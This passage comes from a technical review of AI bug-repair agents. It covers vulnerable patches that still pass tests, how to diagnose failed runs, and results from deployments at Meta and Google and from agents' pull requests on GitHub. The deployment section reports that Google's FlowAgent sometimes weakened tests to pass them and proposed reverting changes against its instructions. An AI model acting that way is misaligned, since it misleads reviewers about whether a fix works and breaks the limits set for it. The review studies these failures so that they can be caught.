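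Rubrics also depend on who writes them. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged, so another maintainer might well write a different rubric for the same task. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge check a sample of their grades but have not yet done so.

### Security flaws in patches that pass

Ordinary tests mostly use harmless inputs, so they rarely reveal a security flaw. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, 2026) ran seven agent systems on 150 Python security tasks. The agents had to fix a known vulnerability in some tasks and write a secure version of insecure code in others. The researchers scanned the patches that passed the functional checks and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. Of 1,030 runs, 170 (16.5%) passed and still had a confirmed vulnerability.

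In one case, a program built a shell command from outside input, so an attacker could add commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because none used a malicious input. Across the 170 cases, 48.2% left out a necessary protection, 30.6% introduced a new flaw and 21.2% had a protection that was too weak. In the systems that included a reviewing agent, the reviewer did not catch these problems.

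Those agents all used GPT-4o mini, and every task was about security, so 16.5% is not the rate for ordinary repairs. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025, *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*) examined the patches that four agent systems had submitted for ordinary issues, the 2,294 tasks of the full SWE-bench. They counted a new vulnerability only if at least two of three scanners flagged the same file and a person confirmed the finding.

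| Source of the patches | Confirmed new vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2 | 2 |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 2 |
| AutoCodeRover | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-agent | 4 | 4 |
| OpenHands | 44 | 11 |

New vulnerabilities were rare, and 35 of the 44 that OpenHands introduced came from three issues. Its patch for one of those issues was more than 500,000 lines long. These counts cover every submitted patch, including those that failed the tests, and the strict method probably missed some flaws. Vulnerable patches tended to change more files. The researchers also tested Llama 3.3 without an agent, and most of the flaws it introduced were in patches for bug reports that lacked a code example, the expected behaviour or the steps to reproduce the bug.

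### A checklist for one patch

A reviewer with a single patch and no gold patch to compare it with can still apply most of these lessons:

1. Run the test for the bug on the old code, then on the new. The agent's own test may be one that passes on both.
2. Run the project's whole test suite, and read any edits to existing tests. A patch that changes a test to make it pass needs a good reason.
3. Search for the same mistake elsewhere. A search of Django's validators for patterns that end in `$` finds the second class.
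4. Vary the input in the report. Try an empty value, a number in place of text, a gap in one list but not the other, and values that the code should still reject.
5. Find out how the error went away. If the patch skips a check, catches an exception or returns early, work out what the original code protected against.
6. Account for every changed line. Remove leftover scripts and any change that the fix doesn't need.
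7. List the points that the issue leaves open, such as the wording of an error message, and either decide them or ask the person who reported the bug.
8. Trace any outside input that reaches a shell command, a file path, a database query or a function that executes text as code. Run a security scanner on the old and new versions and compare the results.
9. Compare the patch with the code around it, and check whether the project already has a function that does the same job. If style is the only objection, send the patch back to the agent with comments, which METR's agents never received.

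## Finding out why a run failed

A failed test or a reviewer's objection can show what is wrong with a patch, but not why the agent wrote it that way. The agent may never have opened the right file, may have misunderstood the bug, or may have run out of budget one step before the fix. The trajectory usually contains the answer, but it can be hundreds of steps long, and the final error often results from a much earlier mistake.

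### Finding the earliest failure

Fan and colleagues label each failed run with the earliest stage that the agent did not complete correctly. They use four stages:

1. **File localization.** The agent never opened or edited the files that had to change.
2. **Line localization.** It found the right file but never focused on the right function or lines.
3. **Patch implementation.** It wrote a fix that was wrong, incomplete or too narrow.
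4. **Verification.** The fix was essentially right, but the agent ran no tests, misread the results or broke something else.

A mistake the agent corrected doesn't count as a failure. System A's first search for `validators.py` failed, but the next one found the file, so localization succeeded.

Suppose an agent fixes only the plain-English username class, and the hidden test for the any-script class fails. The patch alone doesn't show which stage failed, so you need the trajectory. If the agent displayed the whole file, it saw both patterns, and the failure occurred at the patch stage. If it displayed only the first 15 lines, it never saw line 20, and the failure occurred at line localization.

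In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) divide a run into five phases: diagnosis, reproduction, hypothesis and plan, implementation, and verification. If verification fails and the agent tries again, they count the new attempt as another pass through the same phases. They then compare a failed run with another agent's successful run on the same bug and look for where the two diverge. Because hypothesis and implementation are separate phases, a reader can tell a wrong explanation of the bug from a badly written edit.

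### Model, scaffold, environment or task

The model is only one of four things that can fail, and some of the others are quicker to check.

| What failed | Signs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A missing package, a blocked download, or a test that changes its result on unchanged code | Run the gold patch, and repeat the failing test several times |
| Task | The patch does what the issue asks, but a test requires a name or behaviour that the issue never mentions | Read the failing test beside the issue |
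| Scaffold | The run ended at a limit, crashed, or called tools that do not exist | Score the files as they stood at the end, then rerun with a higher limit or other tools |
| Model | The agent had the information and tools it needed and still went wrong | Rerun the task, then try a different model in the same scaffold |

Smytzek and colleagues found several of these causes when they inspected 48 runs in which an agent was given a cause chain and failed a task it had solved without one. In 15 runs the agent fixed only part of the problem, and in 13 it produced no patch. In eight it changed the right place in the wrong way, and in seven it changed a different place from the one the developers had changed. Three runs failed only because of an unreliable test that the patch did not touch. In the same experiment, Agentless with Claude Haiku 4.5 crashed with an internal error in at least one of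 its two runs on 14 of the 300 tasks.

Rerunning matters because a single failure may be bad luck, as Bahrami and colleagues showed with eight repeated runs. If an agent fails a task once and solves it seven times, there may be no lasting cause to find.

### Which stage fails most

Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every failed SWE-bench Verified run in their experiments with the largest context window. The table covers the runs that used file tools, a to-do list and the two-threshold history procedure.

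| Model | Failed runs out of 500 | File localization | Line localization | Patch | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 374 | 56.3% | 9.1% | 32.4% | 2.1% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 280 | 44.3% | 8.9% | 44.6% | 2.1% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 171 | 16.4% | 11.7% | 64.9% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 157 | 16.0% | 16.7% | 60.3% | 7.1% |

In failed runs, the weakest model mostly didn't reach the right file, while the two strongest usually reached it but wrote the wrong fix. Patch failures make up a larger share of the stronger models' failures because these models have fewer localization failures, not because they write worse patches. File localization failures fell from about 210 with the 30B model to 28 with the 550B model, while patch failures fell only from about 121 to 111. The 550B model also reached the right lines far more often, and about 25% of those runs failed at the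 patch stage, compared with about 47% for the 30B model.

Liang and colleagues drew their training data from a set of runs, of which 27.4%, or about 2,300, failed. They classified these failures using signals their software already recorded, rather than using a judging model.

| Category | Signal | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Patch quality | All the expected tests ran, and at least one failed | 75.7% |
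| No valid patch | The run ended without a usable change to the code | 13.2% |
| Localization | The agent edited a plausible place, but the final check missed some of the expected tests | 8.7% |
| Environment | Problems with the setup or test software blocked the run | 2.4% |

The environment share is low partly because the researchers discarded the 2.5% of candidate tasks that failed during setup and the 20.8% whose tests would not run properly before they ran any agent. A team that runs an agent on an arbitrary project has no such filter and should expect more environment failures.

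Most failed runs in the other studies also reached the right file. Majgaonkar and colleagues compared published runs of OpenHands and SWE-agent with runs of Prometheus, a newer agent designed to understand the whole codebase. On SWE-bench Verified, 59% to 67% of the failed patches changed every file that the gold patch changes, as did 92% to 96% of the successful ones. On SWE-bench Lite, 73% to 81% of the failed patches did. A missed function is a much weaker sign of failure than a missed file, since only 21% to 34% of the successful patches changed every function that the gold patch changes.

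The labels differ on larger tasks. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) has 48 tasks, each requiring an agent to carry out all the changes between two releases of a Python project, which span 21 files on average. GPT-5 mini gave each failed SWE-agent run one of seven labels: syntax error, tool use, incorrect implementation, instruction following, stuck in a loop, gave up prematurely, or other. Over 60% of GPT-5's failures were labelled instruction following, meaning that it misread the release notes. The most common label for Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-120B was incorrect implementation.

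Misreading is probably less common in ordinary bug fixing, because the reports are shorter. Task descriptions in *SWE-EVO* average about 2,400 words, while a report like Grosse's is a few paragraphs long.

### Loops

The simplest loop in a log is the same command with the same arguments, several times in a row. Fan and colleagues' scaffold counts these repeats. After five identical calls, it reminds the agent to try something else or, if the calls succeeded, to move on because the agent already has the result. After eight identical calls that all fail, it ends the run.

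Any change in the arguments resets the count, so the check doesn't stop an agent that is paging through a long file. It also misses an agent that keeps rewording a failing command, though LivePlan's rule against more than seven consecutive steps in one phase can catch some of those cases. Ending a loop saves money, but the agent still has to find a better approach, and the check's effect on success is unknown because Fan and colleagues kept it on in every experiment.

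### Giving up early

When a run ends after a few steps without an edit, the model may have stopped too soon or called a tool the scaffold doesn't have. The last command in the log usually shows which happened. A model that stops too soon needs a prompt to continue, and one that calls missing tools needs the interface it was trained with.

The to-do list was the most effective remedy for the 30B Nemotron model. With the list, 10.4% of that model's runs ended while the agent was still looking for the fault, compared with 58.4% without it. The 120B model showed no such benefit, as 24.4% of its runs ended without an edit when it had the list and 15.6% when it didn't. Part of that increase may be chance, because the share varied from 16.6% to 24.4% across settings that all included the list.

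Another remedy is to refuse empty submissions, as the scaffold used by Liang and colleagues does. This can keep an agent from quitting, but 13.2% of their failures still ended without a valid patch.

### A wrong hypothesis never revised

In one type of failed run, each edit produces a new error, and the agent adds code to handle that error without reconsidering its explanation of the bug.

Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a SymPy bug, `sympy-12236`, in which dividing polynomials gave a wrong answer. All three agents reproduced it. SWE-agent's hypothesis was that the code used whole-number division where it needed fractions. It added a check for this and solved the task. Prometheus and OpenHands both attributed the bug to the way the `apart` function handled symbols. Their changes caused further errors, which they tried to patch. Prometheus went through several rounds of reasoning without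 reconsidering its first diagnosis. OpenHands got the output it expected from its own tests, but the patch it submitted failed the project's test for division.

Models often misdiagnose bugs even when they don't have to search for the code. Cai and colleagues gave their models the buggy code directly, and many repairs still changed code unrelated to the cause. Another 18.5% of the flawed repairs changed the relevant statements but took a fundamentally wrong approach.

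Most remedies tried so far are instructions or tools for reconsidering a diagnosis, such as RepairAgent's option to discard a hypothesis. The effect of each is hard to measure separately. Cai and colleagues had models predict which lines the failing tests would run, then write a patch. The share of GPT-5's patches that passed the developers' tests rose from 26.3% with the basic prompt to 55.9%. But the new prompt also supplied the failing tests, which may explain much of the gain. Cause chains have stronger evidence behind them, because an agent can check its explanation against facts from the failing run. But they need a correct failing test. Without one, a fresh attempt may be the most efficient option, since the wrong idea isn't in its history.

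### Partial fixes

A partial fix makes some of the fail-to-pass tests pass and leaves others failing. The agent's search results in the log often list several places with the same fault, but the agent edits only one.

Cai and colleagues give an example from Jackson, a Java library for processing data. The developers changed two code paths that handle missing values, but Claude's patch changed only one. Repairs like this made up about 9% of the flawed ones.

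Le and colleagues propose a score that measures how far a partial fix got:

```
if every pass-to-pass test passes:
    fix rate = fail-to-pass tests that now pass / all fail-to-pass tests
otherwise:
    fix rate = 0
```

Suppose the username task had one fail-to-pass test for each validator class. A patch that fixes only the plain-English class would score 1/2, or 0 if it also made Django reject `alice`. Because all tests are weighted equally, a score of 1/2 doesn't mean that half the work is done. A patch that scores 0 can still have made progress, so it helps to count repaired tests and newly broken ones separately. An agent that repairs no tests has probably misunderstood the bug, while one that repairs them all but breaks an old test may be one small edit from a correct patch.

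Computing the score requires the hidden tests, so it can diagnose only benchmark runs. During a repair, the agent can search for the same mistake elsewhere before submitting and write a test for each place it finds.

### Drifting from the plan

An agent can plan the right fix and still fail to write it. In the task `pylint-6258`, Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, ignored the user's list of files to skip when it searched folders recursively. Prometheus couldn't reproduce the bug, but it worked out from the code that the filter for skipped files ran too late, and it planned the right change. It then kept reading about how Pylint stores its settings until it reached a limit, and it produced no patch. OpenHands solved the task by changing one method so that the method could read those settings.

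The sign of this failure is that the agent states a plan, then takes many steps that don't carry it out. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, repeating the plan during the run and blocking out-of-order steps both helped. Advising Prometheus to make its planned edit and test it would have been enough to get a first attempt.

### Failing to stop

When Smytzek and colleagues gave SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 no diagnosis, it hit its budget in 223 of 300 runs, and the files it had at that point resolved the task in 10 of them. When they gave it a cause chain as the diagnosis, it hit the budget in 254 runs, and its files resolved the task in 129 of them. In those 129 runs, the agent had already made a correct change but kept working until it reached the budget.

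These numbers show why budget failures need further investigation. The 129 runs counted as successes only because SWE-agent submits its work when it reaches the limit, and mini-SWE-agent does not. The runs without a diagnosis mostly lacked a correct patch, and telling the agent to stop sooner wouldn't have produced one.

Counting the steps after the last edit to the program helps to recognize the pattern. Leftover files are another clue. With the cause chain, 206 of the 282 patches from SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 included files the agent had created for itself, probably because the limit cut it off before it could remove them.

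Length alone is a poor sign that a run will fail. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were 13% to 83% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. They counted each piece of reasoning, action and result as a separate step. SWE-agent averaged 180 steps in its failures on Verified and 152 in its successes. The typical spread was nearly 60 steps in both groups, so a cutoff at 180 would stop many runs that would have succeeded. Harder bugs also take more work, which may explain much of the difference in length.

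A rule based on repeated passing tests saves more reliably. A to-do list also shortens the end of a run, cutting the median run from 108 turns to 74 for the 550B Nemotron model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral.

### How far to trust the labels

Many of these categories come from a judging model. Fan and colleagues compared their judge's labels with those of three people and found that they matched in 87.5% to 100% of cases, but the people checked only 50 failure-stage labels. The judge received only the final part of each trajectory, along with the issue, the agent's patch and the names of the files in the gold patch, so it had to infer much of the early part of the run. Le and colleagues have not yet compared their labels with human ones.

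Papers can also use the same word for different failures. Fan and colleagues use "localization" for a failure to reach the right code, Liang and colleagues for a run that seems to have fixed only part of the bug, and Cai and colleagues for a change to code that isn't the cause. Adding or averaging their percentages would be meaningless.

The earliest-failure rule also undercounts bad testing. If an agent writes a wrong patch and then accepts it because of a useless test, the run is labeled a patch failure. So the 2% to 7% of failures labeled as verification don't show that agents test well, and Xu and Wu's replays show that they often don't.

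None of these sets of categories has one for faulty tasks. If the 550B model failed all of the roughly 82 Verified tasks that OpenAI found faulty, they would make up nearly half of its 171 failures, and the judge would have classified each one as the agent's error. An agent can still pass some of those tasks, so the real share is probably smaller.

Even an accurate label doesn't show what would have made the run succeed. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct location and cause of each bug, it solved only about a quarter of the Verified tasks it had failed. The reliable way to test a diagnosis is to change the suspected cause, run the task again several times, and see whether the result changes.

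### What has faded and what persists

Loops, early stopping and broken tool calls are less common in stronger models. Among the OpenAI models that Le and colleagues examined, o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were more likely than GPT-5 to loop or stop early, and GPT-5 seldom failed because of syntax or tools. The 30B Nemotron model missed the right file in more than 40% of all runs, compared with about 5% for Mistral and the 550B model. These failures depend more on the model than on the year. The 30B model still had all of them in 2026, so a team that runs a small model on its own machines should look for them first.

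About 15% of the flawed repairs that Cai and colleagues examined didn't compile. Their models wrote patches from a prompt and couldn't run anything. An agent that runs its code sees such an error at once and can usually correct it.

Wrong and incomplete fixes still appear in every study. Agents also stop too late in every study, even with recent models such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. They still trust tests that can't detect the bug.

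There is little evidence about the strongest models, because the models in these studies fail far more often. The strongest models fail few Verified tasks, and when they do, the task itself may be flawed, so it makes sense to read the failing test and the issue before looking for a mistake in the trajectory.

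## Using repair agents on live bug reports

For every benchmark task, somebody has checked that the bug is real, that a code change fixes it and that a test can recognize the fix. Reports in a live bug tracker come without these checks. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* looked for the fixes behind 407 closed issues from 107 projects and could confirm a fix for only 221. Mistakes also do more harm on live reports, because a person has to read a wrong patch before rejecting it.

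### Reports as people write them

*Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,000 bugs from Google's internal tracker with SWE-bench. About 60% of SWE-bench issues contain at least two words that look like names from code, such as `UsernameValidator`, but only 18% of Google's reports do. Grosse named the faulty class, but an ordinary user might write only that two accounts seem to have the same name, which gives a text search little to work with. Google's fixes were also larger. Almost all SWE-bench fixes change fewer than 100 lines, compared with about 40% of Google's.

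The researchers then ran Passerine, an agent modelled on SWE-agent, 20 times on each of 178 bugs, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. They counted a patch as correct if it had the same effect as the developers' fix.

| Who reported the bug | Bugs | At least one patch passed the tests | At least one patch was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Sanitizers, which watch running programs for errors such as misuse of memory | 50 | 78% | 62% |
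| A tool that finds tests whose result depends on their order | 50 | 68% | 24% |

The automated reports usually included instructions for reproducing the failure. Among bugs for which Passerine found no passing patch, it edited the right file in 53.8% of runs on automatically reported bugs, compared with 3.5% of runs on bugs that people reported. Better reports probably explain part of that gap, but the bugs that people reported also needed more complex fixes. The success rates are out of date because the model is several generations old.

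### Company deployments

Both of the large deployments described here start from a failing test, so the agent has a goal it can check.

At Meta, an agent starts work when a test fails in the company's shared code. The agent writes a patch, a judging model screens it, and an engineer reviews it. Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025) report in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* that the agent published 1,589 patches from February to April 2025. Engineers reviewed 1,285 and merged 405, or 25.5% of the published patches.

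In a sample of 100 comments from engineers, the most common complaint (47 comments) was that somebody had already fixed the test or that it failed at random. Meta's team now has the software confirm that the test fails reliably before the agent starts and check whether a person has already proposed a fix. In another 19 comments, engineers said partly correct patches were a useful starting point.

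Google's FlowAgent, which is newer and much larger, tries to repair a developer's change before it enters the shared code (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026, *Catching Developers in the Flow*). The software skips unreliable tests, changes made by automated tools, and changes of more than 100 files or 1,000 lines. The agent then has 30 minutes and 100 tool calls to make the tests pass. If the developer has moved on in the meantime, the software discards the fix.

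| Stage, since October 2025 | Changes | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had failing tests | 2,567,829 | – |
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 | 30.4% |
| It found a fix that passed | 421,818 | 53.9% |
| It posted the fix | 295,508 | 70.1% |
| A developer previewed the fix | 65,069 | 22.0% |
| A developer applied the fix | 28,554 | 43.9% |

Developers applied 9.7% of the posted fixes, but nobody opened most of the rest, so this rate doesn't measure how many were correct. Before the launch, three experienced developers judged FlowAgent's fixes for 195 randomly chosen failures and found 131 (67%) correct, although they did not own the code.

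Speed probably affects whether developers use a fix. FlowAgent took a median of 9.85 minutes to produce one, but a quarter of developers had made their next edit within 6.72 minutes of the failure. One developer said the agent's answer was right and would have saved a lot of time if it had arrived before the manual search. The unused work also takes a lot of computation. FlowAgent has processed 643 billion tokens, or about 22.5 million for each change to which a developer applied a fix.

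Some of the rejected fixes weakened the test instead of fixing the bug. In one, FlowAgent told the test system to ignore the failing test, and in another it wrapped the check in code that suppressed the error. It also sometimes proposed undoing the developer's change, although its instructions forbade this. Ziftci and colleagues are adding a step to catch such fixes, and Meta's team built a similar check for patches that mostly reverse the change that broke the test.

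Meta sent each patch to an engineer for review, while Google displayed fixes to developers who were already working on the problem and could ignore them. Comparing Meta's 25.5% with Google's 9.7% therefore doesn't show which agent is better.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Open-source projects provide public evidence from a wider range of agents. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined 8,106 bug-fix pull requests from AIDev, a collection of agents' work on GitHub. The data come from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

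| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 4,338 | 81.6% | 14.2% | 4.2% |
| Cursor | 411 | 68.4% | 20.4% | 11.2% |
| Claude Code | 115 | 57.4% | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Devin | 1,249 | 42.9% | 54.0% | 3.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,993 | 42.4% | 35.8% | 21.8% |
| All | 8,106 | 65.0% | 26.1% | 8.9% |

Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, used the same collection and reported that developers rejected 46.4% of fixes. The two results agree once you account for what each study counts. Abujadallah and colleagues exclude Codex, because a label is the only sign of its involvement, and pull requests that are still open. Projects closed 1,497 of the remaining 3,225, the same number Alam and colleagues found for those four agents.

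A pull request may be closed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its fix. Alam and colleagues read 326 closed pull requests and found that in 22.1%, another pull request had already resolved the issue. Another 9.2% were closed for inactivity, and 8.0% concerned minor or obsolete issues. Failed tests accounted for 18.1%, and incorrect or incomplete fixes for 15.3%. These reasons are uncertain, since Abujadallah and colleagues could find no clear reason for almost half of the 306 in their sample.

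Acceptance also depends on the type of project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of patches meant to speed up code, found that maintainers accepted 84% to 87% of Codex's patches to content projects and libraries, but 56% of those to programming-language projects. For GitHub Copilot, the rates were 68% for libraries and 41% to 44% for programming languages, big-data systems and build tools. The agents' patches were unevenly spread across these types, so an agent's overall acceptance rate partly reflects the types of project it patched.

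### Whether merged code lasts

A merge is weak evidence that a patch is right, partly because many projects barely review agents' work. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (*Who Finishes the Job?*, 2026) cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. They therefore followed merged pull requests of all kinds for 30 days, looking for later fixes that touched the same files. They used a model, checked against human labels, to judge whether each later fix corrected the earlier change.

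Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 4.5% needed a follow-up fix. In the period that also had human data, the rates were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The same agent opened 69.6% of the follow-up fixes, though a person may have asked it to.

Other researchers measure how long merged lines stay unchanged, and they disagree about whether agents' code lasts. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, traced much of the disagreement to method. They analysed 854,139 lines from 215 repositories in 88 ways. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed developers changing its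 code sooner when each line counted as independent evidence. That assumption exaggerates the evidence, because one commit can rewrite a thousand lines at once. When the researchers corrected for this, only three of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

### Declining bugs and filtering patches

A company can reduce wasted reviews by attempting fewer bugs and showing fewer patches. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, added both filters to Google's agent:

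1. **Decline.** A model reads the bug's title and description and predicts whether the agent will succeed. Its guidelines favour clear reports that point to the code and need a small fix. If the probability of success is below 0.5, the agent doesn't try.
2. **Run checks.** After the repair, the software builds the program and runs tests close to the changed files. It drops patches that fail, along with any run whose last test command failed.
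3. **Write a specification.** A model reads the report and the original files and lists what a correct fix must do.
4. **Judge.** A second model call compares the patch and its test results with that list, and gives a verdict and a confidence score.

They tested the filters on 174 human-reported bugs, with 20 attempts at each. A patch counted as correct if it passed a hidden test. The last two columns follow from the first two, assuming a reviewer reads one patch per bug.

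| Filters | Bugs left | Chance that a patch is correct | Correct patches expected | Reviews per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | 8.9 |
| Decline only | 39 | 21% | 8 | 4.8 |
| Decline, then judge | 33 | 29% | 10 | 3.4 |
| Same, keeping the top quarter of patches by score | 25 | 35% | 9 | 2.9 |
| Same, keeping the top tenth | 12 | 53% | 6 | 1.9 |

The filters save reviewers a lot of work, but they also reject good fixes. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of 20 attempts, and the first filter rejected about 30 of those 47.

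The judge can also repeat the agent's misreading of a report. One report asked for numbers without a decimal point in one particular case, but the agent removed the decimal point everywhere. The judge accepted the patch because the model that wrote the specification had overlooked the same condition.

### When a filter pays

Suppose an agent writes patches for 100 bugs, 40 of the patches are correct, and every patch takes 30 minutes to review. Without a filter, reviewers spend 50 hours to get 40 fixes, or 75 minutes per fix.

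Now add the judge from step 4. In Google's test, it kept 76% of the correct patches and rejected 58% of the wrong ones.

| | No filter | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches shown | 40 | 30.4 |
| Wrong patches shown | 60 | 25.2 |
| Hours of review | 50 | 27.8 |
| Minutes of review per correct patch | 75 | 55 |

The judge saves 22.2 hours and loses 9.6 correct fixes. Whether that is a good trade depends on how long a developer would take to fix each bug by hand. The filter is worth using if that time is below:

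```
break-even time = t × (1 + (1 − p) × r / (p × (1 − k)))
```

Here `t` is the review time, `p` is the share of patches that are correct, `k` is the share of correct patches that the filter keeps, and `r` is the share of wrong patches that it rejects. In the example, the result is 139 minutes. If fixing a bug by hand takes less than 55 minutes, using the agent wastes time even with the filter. Between 55 and 139 minutes, the filter helps. Above 139 minutes, it is better to review every patch, because the filter loses more time by rejecting correct patches than it saves on reviews.

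A filter matters most for a weak agent. The break-even time rises to about ten hours if only 11% of patches are correct and falls to 38 minutes if 90% are. Since 38 minutes is only slightly longer than the review itself, the filter is hardly worth running in the 90% case.

The example leaves out the harm from a wrong patch that a reviewer accepts by mistake, and the trust that developers lose after a run of bad patches. Both make a filter more valuable. The example also assumes that the filter works equally well on any agent's patches. Meta's judge had a different balance of errors from the filter in the example. In a test on 244 patches, it kept 46 of the 57 acceptable ones but rejected only 72 of the 187 unacceptable ones.

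### Bugs that nobody has reported

*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find a bug as well as fix it. The benchmark has 200 tasks, each from a different open-source web application. The agent receives the code and a running copy of the application, and is asked, for example, to find and fix problems in board sharing. A second agent then uses the repaired application through a browser to check whether the target bug is gone and whether nearby features still work.

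The best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6 in the Cursor scaffold, passed 59.0% of the tasks. Each agent kept existing features working in 97.5% to 100% of tasks. Five of the agents scored between 35.0% and 51.5% at first, and about 96% when the researchers gave them a detailed description of the bug. Agents would probably score lower with ordinary reports, because these descriptions were exact and the researchers had chosen bugs that are obvious once seen.

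On average, agents reached the faulty feature in 75.4% of runs but recognized the faulty behaviour in only 50.0%. In one application, a board shared with a colleague never appeared in the colleague's sidebar. Claude Opus 5 saw the empty sidebar and decided that it was intentional because the project's existing tests expected it. Agents also seldom used the application as a person would. Without an instruction to test in the browser, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a browser on only two of the 200 tasks.

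### Requirements that arrive in pieces

Users often explain what they want only after seeing a first attempt. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this situation, using 75 tasks adapted from three benchmarks. A language model plays a demanding developer who starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and reveals further requirements one at a time. The tasks include refactoring (reorganizing code without changing its behaviour), so they don't measure bug fixing alone.

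Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had all the requirements at the start and 26.7% when a simulated user gave them in conversation. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. The conversation also more than doubled the cost for both models. The simulated user's fussy manner explains only part of the drop, since each model still solved only 29.3% with a plainer simulated user who handed over requirements when the agent asked.

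A model labelled the causes of 287 failed runs. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. In another 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned a necessary requirement, so the benchmark was at fault. Some scaffolds already keep the agent's own to-do list and show it to the model at every turn. Doing the same with a list of the user's requirements could reduce forgetting, but nobody has tested that here.

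### When a crash defines the goal

Security bug reports often include an input that crashes the program. The agent can run that input before and after its edit, so it has a reliable reproduction test without having to write one. PatchAgent, a 2025 agent for repairing vulnerabilities, fixed more than 90% of the 178 vulnerabilities it was tested on.

That success doesn't carry over to all software. *SoK* (2026) studies how bugs in operating-system kernels get from discovery to repair. It tested 13 configurations, including recent agents built on Claude Fable 5 and Codex, on 80 kernel crashes. No configuration that had to locate the fault itself repaired more than five crashes. Finding the faulty code was much easier than writing correct kernel logic. A model judged which patches were correct, and it agreed with the researchers on 89% of a sample.

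A patch that stops a crash can still be unacceptable. Cambronero and colleagues examined 50 sanitizer bugs at Google, each with a reproduction test. A patch picked at random from those that passed the test was acceptable about half the time. If a reviewer looked at four of them, the chance that at least one was acceptable rose to 74%.

The judging model added little for the two most common kinds of bug in the set, data races and the use of uninitialized values. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same data at once without coordination. An agent can remove one by adding a lock, which makes one part wait for the other. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that such a patch can pass every check but still be unacceptable because it locks more of the program than necessary.
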